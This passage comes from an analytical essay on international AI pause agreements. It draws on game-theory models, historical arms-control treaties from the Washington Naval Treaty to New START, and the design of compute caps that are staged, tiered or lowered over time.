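Delays of this size occur in practice. Anthropic released a model similar to Mythos Preview three and a half months after it first used Mythos Preview internally, a delay that would be only just short enough in the first row. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. Admitting evaluators, as Amodei and Altman promised to do, is a small burden, but it might therefore do more for mutual restraint than one would expect, provided that rivals learn what the evaluators see.

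This conclusion appears to conflict with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that knowledge makes races more dangerous. The teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that can respond use the same knowledge to punish cheating, but transparency can backfire for them too. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never restart, faster detection means each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other only moderately, a little more transparency can therefore prevent an early stop that would otherwise have been possible.

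### Where the two models differ

Gan studies a leader and a follower that freeze their positions, while Fudenberg and Koh's main results on detection concern equal firms that keep moving. Inspections in Gan's game cost money and succeed at random, whereas Fudenberg and Koh assume that cheating is always discovered, at no cost, after a fixed delay. Gan's countries also accumulate chips during a pause, while the top speed of Fudenberg and Koh's firms stays fixed. If that speed rose over time, a cheater could build a larger lead before discovery, and the longest tolerable delay would presumably shrink, much as Gan's response window does.

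The models also differ on how greater danger affects restraint. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a higher risk of disaster always favors pacing, because a firm that cheats is exposed to the disaster too. In Gan's game, a higher risk can weaken an agreement by making a country afraid to retaliate when its rival breaks out. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the side that breaks out can return to restraint. Gan assumes that it cannot, while the firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can slow down again at any time.

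Fudenberg and Koh's thresholds are less arbitrary than Gan's month 18.9 because they are formulas that hold for a range of values. But nobody has measured α, β, *g* or λ for AI companies, and the formulas depend on the assumed form of profits and on a safety threshold that both firms can see. Neither paper establishes whether the United States and China, or Anthropic and OpenAI, are in a position to cooperate today.

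### Followers that sign nothing

Both agreement models have only two players. A note in *Racing to Ruin* extends one of its results to any number of firms. If each firm can see immediately when another stops, and all know that the others are rational, each can stop, expecting the rest to follow. This reasoning fails if even one developer never stops. In the paper's two-firm model, every equilibrium ends in disaster when the firms are not confident enough that their rival is rational. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

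Open-weight developers that refuse to sign a pause agreement are especially hard to deter. The threat that others will resume racing deters developers from breaking a pause. An open-weight developer has little to fear from this and might even welcome it, because the leaders would again be producing models it could learn from.

An open release upsets the balance between the signers less than a secret breakout would, because both can download the model, but it still gives the follower a better starting point for cheating. In the invented example, the follower begins 12 points behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Downloading a model 6 points behind the frontier would cut that to about eight months. A model less than 4.6 points behind would cut it below Gan's critical window of 6.89 months, and the agreement would fail even though neither signer had cheated. If an outsider passed the frozen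 frontier, both signers would be behind.

The strongest open-weight developers of 2026 are Chinese, so an agreement that Beijing enforced at home would cover them. For other developers, Stafford and Trager (*The IAEA Solution*, 2022) suggest a trade in which the leader shares some discoveries and the follower gives up the dangerous line of research. They argue that this can work where payments fail, because the follower can still resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. When the rewards for winning are high, though, the trade works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. It would also offer little to a developer that can already get most of what it needs from published research and other companies' open models.

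## How arms treaties treated leading and lagging powers

Rival governments have several times negotiated limits on weapons while one of them was ahead. The leader had to decide whether to let the others catch up, and the others had to decide whether to accept a limit that kept them behind. The treaties show what governments wanted in return for giving up a lead or a chance to catch up, which researchers have to assume when they build game models. There are too few treaties to settle how the United States and China would behave over AI.

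### Five, five and three

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building the large fleets they had begun during the war, and Britain had to try to match them. At a conference in Washington in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that nobody start a capital ship (in practice a battleship or battlecruiser) for ten years, that each navy scrap the ones it was building, and that Britain, the United States and Japan fix their total tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6. The treaty of February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each.

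In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the leading naval power, agreed to parity with the United States. The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online reports that the Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147:100:70.5. That count overstated Britain's lead, because many of its ships were nearly obsolete. Parity was still a real concession, which Britain made because it expected to finish third if the naval race continued. The treaty also set no limit on the total tonnage of cruisers, which Britain needed to guard its long sea routes.

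Japan's navy had calculated that it needed 70 percent of an opponent's strength to win a war in the western Pacific. American planners had reached a similar figure, so they insisted on limiting Japan to 60 percent. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and chief delegate, overruled his officers and accepted. In return he got Article XIX, which barred new fortifications on many Pacific islands. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that this gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite its smaller fleet. Hughes gave up little, since he believed Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

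Katō also recognized that a limit would hold down the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The American economy was several times the size of Japan's, so in an open race Japan might have ended up with much less than 60 percent.

### Cruisers and Japan's withdrawal

The ratio for capital ships lasted as long as the Washington treaty. In the London treaty of 1930, the powers extended the pause in building capital ships through 1936, and Britain, the United States and Japan cut theirs to 15, 15 and 9, a ratio of exactly 5:5:3.

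The rivalry moved to cruisers, which the Washington treaty limited to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns each but did not limit in number. The navies built ships up to that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a cruiser limit, but the London treaty set one. It allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and parity in submarines. The United States also agreed to finish its last three heavy cruisers late, so that Japan would have about 70 percent in that class too until the treaty ran out. France and Italy stayed out of these limits, so the other three powers reserved the right to exceed the limits if an outsider's shipbuilding threatened them.

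Japan got better terms in 1930 than in 1922, but its naval officers had begun to challenge the whole arrangement. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded parity, walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936, and was free of all limits by the end of that year. It then built the battleship Yamato behind screens that hid its size from foreign navies. The ship displaced about 64,000 tons, compared with the old limit of 35,000.

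Japan's relative strength had not declined under the treaties, but politics in Tokyo had changed. Officers who found second place humiliating had pushed aside the men who thought it served Japan's interests. A ratio that a lagging power accepts for good reasons can still fail if a later government no longer accepts those reasons.

### Unequal missiles in 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed that it and the Soviet Union freeze their long-range nuclear forces. The Soviet Union refused. It objected to inspections, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) notes in an appendix that a freeze would also have left it with a smaller force than the United States. The Soviet Union then caught up. The United States stopped at 1,054 intercontinental ballistic missiles in 1967. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* reports that the Soviet total rose from around 1,000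 to around 1,500 during the next serious talks, from 1969 to 1972.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks produced SALT I, whose Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the figures.

| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine missiles at signing | 656 | 740 |
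| Both together | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Ceiling for submarine missiles | 710 | 950 |

*Either side could reach its submarine ceiling only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one. The Soviet figures include launchers under construction.*

The United States, which had the more advanced arsenal, accepted a limit that allowed the Soviet Union 38 percent more launchers. The Pentagon's official history, *SALT II*, explains the difference as compensation for American advantages. American missiles were more accurate, and many carried MIRVs, sets of warheads that separate and strike different targets. The agreement did not limit accuracy, warheads or bombers. It also stopped a Soviet buildup that the United States was not trying to match. At the earlier rate of about 200 ICBMs a year, the Soviet Union could have added about a thousand during the agreement's five years.

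This bargain was weak because it limited Soviet numbers without securing the American technical lead. The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), the Soviet Union soon caught up with the roughly 2,200 warheads on American ICBMs and was adding about 500 a year. Soviet missiles were also larger and could carry more. According to *Diverting the Arms Race*, President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had misjudged the speed of the Soviet program after opponents in the White House and the Pentagon defeated a proposed ban on MIRVs. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had considered "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully," as quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2016). The two countries added 12,000 warheads in the decade after SALT I, according to Atomic Archive's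 *Easing The Tensions*.

### The Senate's demand for equality

Before the agreement took effect, Senator Henry Jackson argued that under a permanent treaty, better technology could not make up for a disadvantage in numbers. "You cannot freeze technology," he said in a hearing described in the Congressional Record (1972). Congress approved the agreement in a joint resolution that September (U.S. Congress, 1972). At Jackson's urging, it also asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits on American intercontinental forces than on Soviet ones.

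At a breakfast in August 1974, Kissinger asked whether the United States could offer the Soviet Union a lead in launchers in return for an American lead in launchers with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, dismissed the idea because he saw little value in MIRVs on missiles that lacked accuracy and carrying capacity.

Setting equal limits was not simple either. In 1972 American officials considered two common ceilings on missiles and bombers. A ceiling at the American level of about 2,200 would have required Soviet cuts, and one at the Soviet level of about 2,500 would have required Congress to pay for a buildup. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev settled on 2,400 each, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The SALT II treaty of 1979 kept those limits at first but lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 starting in 1981, according to the text published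 by the American Presidency Project. The Senate never ratified the treaty, but both countries said they would observe it, and the United States dropped that commitment in 1986.

Nixon could accept unequal numbers in a five-year stopgap, but a permanent treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and few senators wanted to defend one that gave the other side the larger number. An AI agreement would face the same test in Washington, and perhaps a similar one in Beijing. Even terms that experts consider balanced may fail if the most visible number looks like a defeat.

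### Unequal cuts to zero

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union, which had more of these missiles, accepted equality even though it had to destroy 1,846 of them, more than twice the 846 that the United States destroyed.

In the 1987 INF Treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to give up more missiles than the United States, partly because its lead had stopped being useful. The Soviet SS-20 could hit targets across Europe, but the new American Pershing 2 could reach the Soviet leadership in Moscow within minutes. The trade removed that threat, which the Soviet Union's own missiles could not do. The treaty also did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States was strong.

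The agreement lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. President Trump also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons.

### A moratorium without inspectors

The closest precedent for a bare promise to pause is the nuclear test moratorium. In the autumn of 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated a permanent ban. They signed no treaty and admitted no inspectors. The United States had carried out nearly 200 tests by then, more than twice as many as the Soviet Union, so a lasting halt would favor the leader.

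The moratorium on nuclear testing lasted almost three years. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not promised to stop testing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on September 1, 1961, with a series of more than 50 tests that it had prepared in secret. The series took about two months and included the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States responded with an underground test two weeks after the Soviets resumed, but could not begin its own large series of atmospheric tests until the following April.

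The breakout worked in that the cheater got months of results before its rival could respond in kind, but the United States kept a large lead in missiles. In 1963 the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and testing moved underground. Coe and Vaynman report that the treaty left out underground tests because the Americans wanted more inspections than the Soviets did, and the powers could not agree.

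### Two classes of states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went furthest in giving leading and lagging powers different legal obligations. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967, which are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspections. In exchange, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

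Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so lagging powers will sometimes accept a permanent second rank. But most members had no weapons program to give up, and several that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, had American protection. Each also gained from its neighbors' promises not to build one. Among the countries that wanted the bomb most, India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea signed but later left and tested a weapon. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) describes Cold War arms control as partly a joint American and Soviet effort to contain challenges to their dominance. On that reading, the treaty is stronger evidence that two leaders can impose limits together than that a strong follower will accept them voluntarily.

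### China's refusal and the end of New START

China is a nuclear-weapon state under that treaty, but it has never accepted a limit on the size of its arsenal. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) puts China's stockpile at around 620 warheads, just over a tenth the size of the American or the Russian one, and reports a Pentagon forecast of more than 1,000 by the end of the decade. Beijing calls three-way limits "not fair, reasonable, or realistic" while the gap is so large (Averre, 2026, *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*). It has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. It opened arms control talks with Washington in November 2023 but suspended them the next year over American arms sales to Taiwan.

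Russia doesn't want China to join talks on those terms either. Evgeny Buzhinsky, a retired Russian general who once ran the defense ministry's treaty department, told Averre that nuclear arms control should be "an agreement between equals," and that if China joined, Britain, France, India and Pakistan should too.

New START, the last arms treaty between the two leading powers, the United States and Russia, capped each at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Putin offered to keep observing its central limits while the two sides worked out a new framework, but Trump turned this down (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, said that extending the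 treaty would not have benefited the United States and pointed to China's "massive and deliberate buildup" (quoted in Cook, *The nuclear time bomb ticking beneath Putin, Xi and Trump*, 2026). Six months after the treaty expired, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington still wanted a better deal that included China and that the two governments were not talking (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, or "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026).

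On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps toward limits, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi did not repeat China's demand for deep cuts first. Trump had told Fox News that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 warheads, which he called "a hard thing to do." If his account is right, China would stop in return for a much smaller gap between the two arsenals.

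The more worrying precedent for AI is that Washington let a limit with an equal rival lapse partly because a third country, with a far smaller but growing arsenal, had never signed. An AI pause between two leading countries or companies could collapse in the same way long before anyone outside it caught up.

China's refusal of a nuclear freeze is weaker evidence about whether it would accept an AI pause. A nuclear freeze would leave China outnumbered nearly ten to one, whereas its AI models trail by months. The earlier cases suggest that lagging powers judge an offer by how they expect to fare without limits. The Soviet Union in 1964 and China today both turned down a freeze while building fast, whereas Japan accepted one in 1922 when it expected to lose ground. If this pattern holds, Chinese leaders who think export controls on chips will hold them back for years have a reason to accept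 a pause, and those encouraged by Kimi K3 have a reason to wait.

Leaders seem to reason in the same way. None of these leading powers gave up an advantage that it expected both to keep and to need. Britain accepted parity when it expected to be overtaken anyway, and the Soviet Union accepted a limit of zero when its lead no longer protected it. The United States accepted fewer launchers because it was sure of its technology.

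### Why most arms races have no treaty

Signed arms treaties are a biased sample, because rivals have far more often armed without any limits. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, since a country could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. They argue that inspections can reveal too much, because a visit that confirms the absence of banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

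In their model, a state that has promised not to arm can try in secret. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the rival detects it with probability τ. Success gains the cheater *G* compared with being caught, and *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, which is the most the rival can offer as a reward and later take away. Leaving aside the discounting of future payoffs, a deal without inspections is possible if

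[λ + τ(1 − λ)] · S ≥ λG − k

Suppose S is 5, G is 50 and k is 0.25, and the state can make one attempt a month. If an attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the rival needs a 13 percent chance of detecting it, and if the chance of success is 8 percent, the rival needs a 73 percent chance of detecting it. The rival therefore needs to watch much more closely for weapons that a country can build quickly.

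If spies and satellites can't reveal enough to deter cheating, the deal needs inspections that can, without revealing so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. In the model, a deal is always possible when inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however tempting it is to cheat.

The interwar naval treaties had no inspections, and American officials regarded a battleship as "easy to count and difficult to hide." Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspections, because conscripts and commercial aircraft factories could switch to war quickly. Britain refused inspections, fearing they would expose how little it had in stock, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard." So the powers limited large warships and kept competing in other forces.

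SALT I succeeded where the freeze of 1964 had failed because satellites could be used to check compliance. Satellite images showed silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the negotiators counted launchers. The INF missiles were small and mobile, and the United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere," until its officials realized that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to American plants. The solution was a narrower form of inspection. The banned SS-20 was made in the same factory as a permitted missile with an identical first stage, so American engineers designed an X-ray device for the factory gate that measured the second stage and showed nothing else.

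This theory explains whether rivals can agree at all better than it explains the ratio. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage, alongside disarmament and stability, as a reason states negotiate, and inspections alone do not easily explain why the United States preferred to limit whatever the Soviet Union had more of. The two accounts are compatible, because what each side can see limits which weapons they can restrict, and each then tries to restrict those in which its rival is ahead.

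### How far the comparison reaches AI

The 1922 battleship ratio held because rivals could see each other's battleships, the ships took years to build, and for a while no other weapon could replace them. Training runs for frontier models only partly meet these conditions.

| | Battleships | Missile launchers | Frontier training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals can see | The ship under construction | Silos and submarines | The data center, but not what its chips are doing |
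| Time to break the limit | Years | Many months | Weeks or months, on chips already installed |
| Where rivalry can move | Cruisers, aircraft | MIRVs, accuracy, bombers | Better methods and data, more computation per answer |
| Whether a rival can copy it | Only by building its own | Only by building its own | Yes, by obtaining the weights |

The largest data centers may be as hard to hide as a shipyard, but their chips can serve customers one day and train a forbidden model the next, whereas a half-built battleship has no civilian use. In this respect AI resembles the aircraft industry of the 1920s, which the naval powers gave up trying to limit. Training runs can also start quickly, which makes the problem worse. Under the naval treaties, a rival had years to respond after work began on a new ship, while the response window in Gan's model starts at a year and shrinks.

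The most serious difficulty is that developers can make up for a limit on training compute by improving their training methods. SALT I had a similar weakness, because it limited missile launchers, which outsiders could count, but not the warheads on each missile, which they couldn't. The Soviet Union took about four years to follow the United States in adopting missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), and both countries had to test them in flight, where the other could watch. A better training method needs no visible test. If training efficiency triples each year, less than six months of progress that only one side had would make up for a 5:3 compute disadvantage.

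SALT I was also possible because each side led in something. The United States leads China in both compute and models, so a treaty could not balance an American advantage against a Chinese one. The United States would have to offer something else, as Hughes did with the Pacific bases, most obviously access to chips. But Hughes gave up fortifications that Congress would not have paid for anyway, whereas chips would directly help China catch up.

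A freeze at the frontier is easier to police than a ban. Coe and Vaynman observe that limiting a country to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides have many. In a freeze, both sides would keep their best models, so a slightly better secret model might change little. That would change if small improvements compounded, with each model helping to build the next.

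AI models can be easily copied, unlike the ships and missiles these treaties limited. Inspectors watched crews destroy the INF missiles and could count what was left. Nobody can show that no copy of a deleted model survives, so an AI agreement could stop new training but could hardly verify a cut in existing capability. Inspections would also carry a greater risk of leaking the technology itself. A British inspector who learned a foreign dockyard's secrets in 1930 would still have needed a battleship built, while an inspector who took a leader's weights would have the finished model. Even a glimpse of the leader's training methods could shorten the follower's catch-up time. The device at the Soviet factory gate is therefore a better precedent for AI than the 1922 naval ratio. Its equivalent would measure how much computation a data center had used for training without revealing anything about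 the model.

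## Compute caps that are staged, tiered or lowered over time

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as training methods improve, so followers can eventually match the leader's last model. Negotiators could change the cap's design in three ways to slow this catch-up or stop it at a chosen point.

A staged cap binds different parties at different dates or levels. In the invented example, the follower starts 12 points behind and gains 2 points a month. If the leader halts immediately and the follower halts three months later, the gap shrinks to 6 points and stays there. The leader gives up half its advantage, an amount both sides know in advance, and the follower gets an incentive to sign. But each side keeps any model it finishes before its own deadline, so developers have a reason to rush through the largest training run they can.

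A tiered cap sets different limits for different classes of developers, countries or models. A higher limit for the leader preserves its advantage, while an exemption for lagging developers lets them catch up and may persuade them to join the agreement.

A ratcheting cap falls as algorithms improve, so that the best model anyone can legally train stays about as capable as before.

### Lowering the cap as methods improve

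If efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, a cap that starts at C₀ holds attainable capability constant when its level after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three to hold effective compute constant. A follower under this falling cap never catches a leader that stopped at 10²⁷, because its effective compute stays at a tenth of the leader's. Under a fixed cap of 10²⁶, the follower would catch up in 2.1 years.

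Nobody knows how fast the cap should fall. Suppose the law assumes that efficiency grows threefold a year. If it grows fivefold instead, the follower catches up after 4.5 years, and if it grows tenfold, after 1.9. If it only doubles, the effective compute allowed under the cap shrinks by a third each year, and new models would be weaker than the ones developers already had.

A cap that follows measured progress doesn't require regulators to guess the rate of progress in advance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes a cap of this kind, which an expert panel would meet regularly to revise, guided by a broad set of capability tests. The panel could adjust the cap when a model reached a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. The paper calls for regulators to be able to act quickly and cites the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission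 update its FLOP threshold without a full vote of Parliament. It gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial cap.

Any such panel would react late. If it met once a year and efficiency tripled between meetings, developers could end the year with three times the effective compute the cap was meant to allow. Quarterly meetings would reduce the excess to a factor of 1.3 if progress was smooth. But the Transformer alone may have cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. A follower that adopted such an invention before the panel met would close most of a tenfold gap in a single training run. The paper recommends a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and a margin would also help offset the panel's delay. It would help less against a method its inventor kept secret, since the panel might never learn how far the cap needed to fall.

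The paper discusses thresholds in terms of how dangerous a model might be and doesn't consider who is ahead. Its rule would still tend to protect the leader by keeping followers from matching models the leader had already trained.

A cap also becomes harder to enforce as it falls, because it takes fewer chips to break it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, gives chip speeds and prices that show how quickly this happens.

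| Years since the start | Cap in FLOP | H100 chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Price of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 | $410 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | $135 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 | $45 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 | $15 million |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 54 | $1.7 million |
| 8 | 1.5 × 10²² | 2 | $60,000 |

*A ratcheting cap with threefold yearly growth in efficiency. The chips run at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, and 16 of them cost $500,000, the 2025 price.*

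The drafters think authorities could easily find a data center with 100,000 of these chips, and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. On those estimates, inspectors could expect to catch violators in the first year but perhaps not by the third. By the fifth year, a small company could afford to break the law, and the table doesn't account for better or cheaper chips. Keeping the cap at 10²⁶ would make it easier to enforce but would permit more capable models that a falling cap would forbid.

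### Unequal caps

A treaty could instead try to preserve the gap by giving the leader a higher cap than the follower. The ratio of their effective compute is then

R = (C₁ / C₂) × (A₁ / A₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the leader's and the follower's caps, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of their methods. If both use the same methods, the second fraction is 1, and R stays equal to the ratio of the caps however much those methods improve.

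Finke assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, as in the earlier example without a cap, it grows about fivefold in seven months. The leader's cap would therefore need to be about five times the follower's, a much more lopsided ratio than the 5:3 that Japan accepted for its battleships and later rejected.

The ratio of the caps stops protecting the leader when the two sides' methods differ. Suppose the caps are 10:1 and the leader has secret methods that are three times as efficient as the follower's, so R is 30. If those methods leak, R falls to 10 without either side breaking a rule. R can also fall if both sides start with the same methods but the follower, pressed by its lower cap, triples its efficiency every year while the leader only doubles its own. R then shrinks by a third each year, and the follower catches up after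 5.7 years. Even if both sides always use the same methods, R may not stay constant, because methods that save more in larger runs would increase the leader's advantage.

Followers have reason to refuse such terms. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman writes that a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing "less like arms control than technologically enforced containment." Even small inequalities can be a problem. The draft treaty would allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centers, and its drafters worry that this could weaken support if governments saw it as unfair.

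The draft treaty, Finke's proposal and the AI Futures Project's Plan A all avoid giving the leading country a higher limit on training. They differ mainly in how they treat methods.

### Banning research as well as large training runs

Besides its ban on training new models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty of November 2025 has rules for other training runs:

- It bans further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP.
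- It allows runs between 10²² FLOP and these limits only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approve in writing. The developer must first show its code and data and may use only techniques on an approved list.
- It leaves runs below 10²² FLOP alone.

The limit on further training (post-training) matters most for open-weight models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Without a separate limit on post-training, a follower could download one of these models and keep training it, producing a model whose total training compute far exceeds the cap on new models.

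The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It covers methods for training across scattered sites and the design of more efficient AI chips, but not research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis. The drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that they have no choice, because if methods kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers too.

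A research ban would make it harder for followers to catch up. A follower limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would need 6.3 years to match a model that the leader had trained with 10²⁷ if the efficiency of training methods tripled every year, and would never match it if methods stopped improving. The draft treaty lists the loss of the American technological lead among its downsides and contains no clause to preserve it. Yet if the ban worked, American companies would keep much of their existing lead, though they couldn't extend it, because they could go on selling their old models without any new rival for as long as the treaty lasted.

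A research ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked, place auditors in high-risk organizations and rely on whistleblowers. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, which is few enough to track. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many millions have some technical knowledge. Inspectors could also check monitored runs against the list of approved techniques, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. They wouldn't detect a discovery this way if a government kept it for later. The drafters concede that a handful of researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

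Secrecy could also make the treaty less stable. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one reader proposed restricting new methods to researchers with security clearances and placing American and Chinese officials in each other's labs. Another asked what would happen if those researchers found an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence. Both governments would know the method and could use it secretly, so the treaty would survive only if each side was too afraid of the technology to try.

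The procedure for changing the thresholds could help a follower. The treaty's technical body can change them immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless a council approves it. The council begins with the United States and China as members, and each has a veto. If they deadlock, the old cap returns, and if methods have improved despite the ban, developers can do more under it than they could before. A follower with a veto that was closing the gap could therefore block any lasting cut to the cap.

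The draft also outlines a staged route to the full agreement. The two countries would start with public commitments, move on to confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs, and adopt the cap only after testing ways to verify it. The drafters note that arms control has usually developed this way. But nothing would limit either side's training during the early stages, so the gap between them might change considerably from the start of talks to the adoption of the cap. Governments could also register chips in stages, starting with the largest data centers, though the drafters warn that this would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

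### Raising the cap and leaving the treaty

A treaty that only lowered its cap would eventually forbid most AI training, so the parties need a way to raise it. Finke studies this problem and uses the term "relaxation condition" for an event that triggers an increase. The cap would rise in steps until it no longer constrained anyone.

Finke compares several possible conditions. A fixed date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the final months getting ready to race. A panel of experts could judge safety more accurately, but governments might disagree with its conclusions. A lack of serious accidents under the cap would be only weak evidence that more powerful systems were safe. Finke recommends postponing the choice. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI,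 catastrophic misuse and disruption of society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

Raising a common cap would probably help the country with more chips, because it could use its extra chips for a larger training run only once the cap exceeded what the follower's chips could support. A follower that has drawn level therefore has a reason to object to every proposed condition for raising the cap, and a leader has a reason to accept weak ones. Finke warns in general terms that some actors may try to keep the limits in place after AI has become safe, while companies may try to satisfy the conditions on paper. Under Finke's plan, a persistent deadlock ends the treaty, which weakens the follower's position. The draft treaty has no end date, so a deadlock would keep its cap in force.

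The two proposals also differ on how quickly a country may leave. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the case of an outsider that has the chips for a training run at the compute limit and is starting to build a data center. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when the work began would be free to train stronger models by the time it finished. But a signatory that noticed the construction two months late would still be bound for two months after the data center was complete.

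A cap that is lowered over time would make this worse. Finke acknowledges that construction times could shorten if the smallest restricted data center became easier to build. If 480 chips were enough to reach the cap, an outsider could presumably install them in much less than four months.

The draft treaty requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal to protect the remaining members from the country that leaves. That country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still use sanctions, sabotage or even force to stop it from building superintelligence. A long notice period gives them time to make sure it complies, but would leave all of them exposed to a fast-moving country outside the treaty. Finke is more concerned with such an outsider, and would leave out a withdrawal clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of developing frontier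 AI. But Finke proposes nothing to preserve the American lead over China within the treaty.

### Publishing the methods

Plan A, from July 2026, would open AI research to everyone. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, summarized it in four principles:

1. Buy time by replacing an explosion of AI-driven AI research with steady progress.
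2. Make companies publish how they train their models and what they are doing in their research clusters, while keeping customers' conversations private.
3. Spread AI widely and let other companies and countries catch up to the frontier.
4. Keep the growth of computing power reversible. If the deal breaks down, the parties destroy the data centers built since it began.

Kokotajlo says the third follows from the first two, and the formula for unequal caps shows why. Publication gives everyone the same methods, so A₁ / A₂ moves toward 1, and a slower frontier gives followers time to use those methods. Plan A makes convergence a goal, while the other proposals either accept it or leave it out.

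Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes a plan whose main limit is on AI capability rather than compute. The United States and China would raise the limit together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at AI about as able as the best human experts and use it to work on safety. Superintelligence would arrive around 2040.

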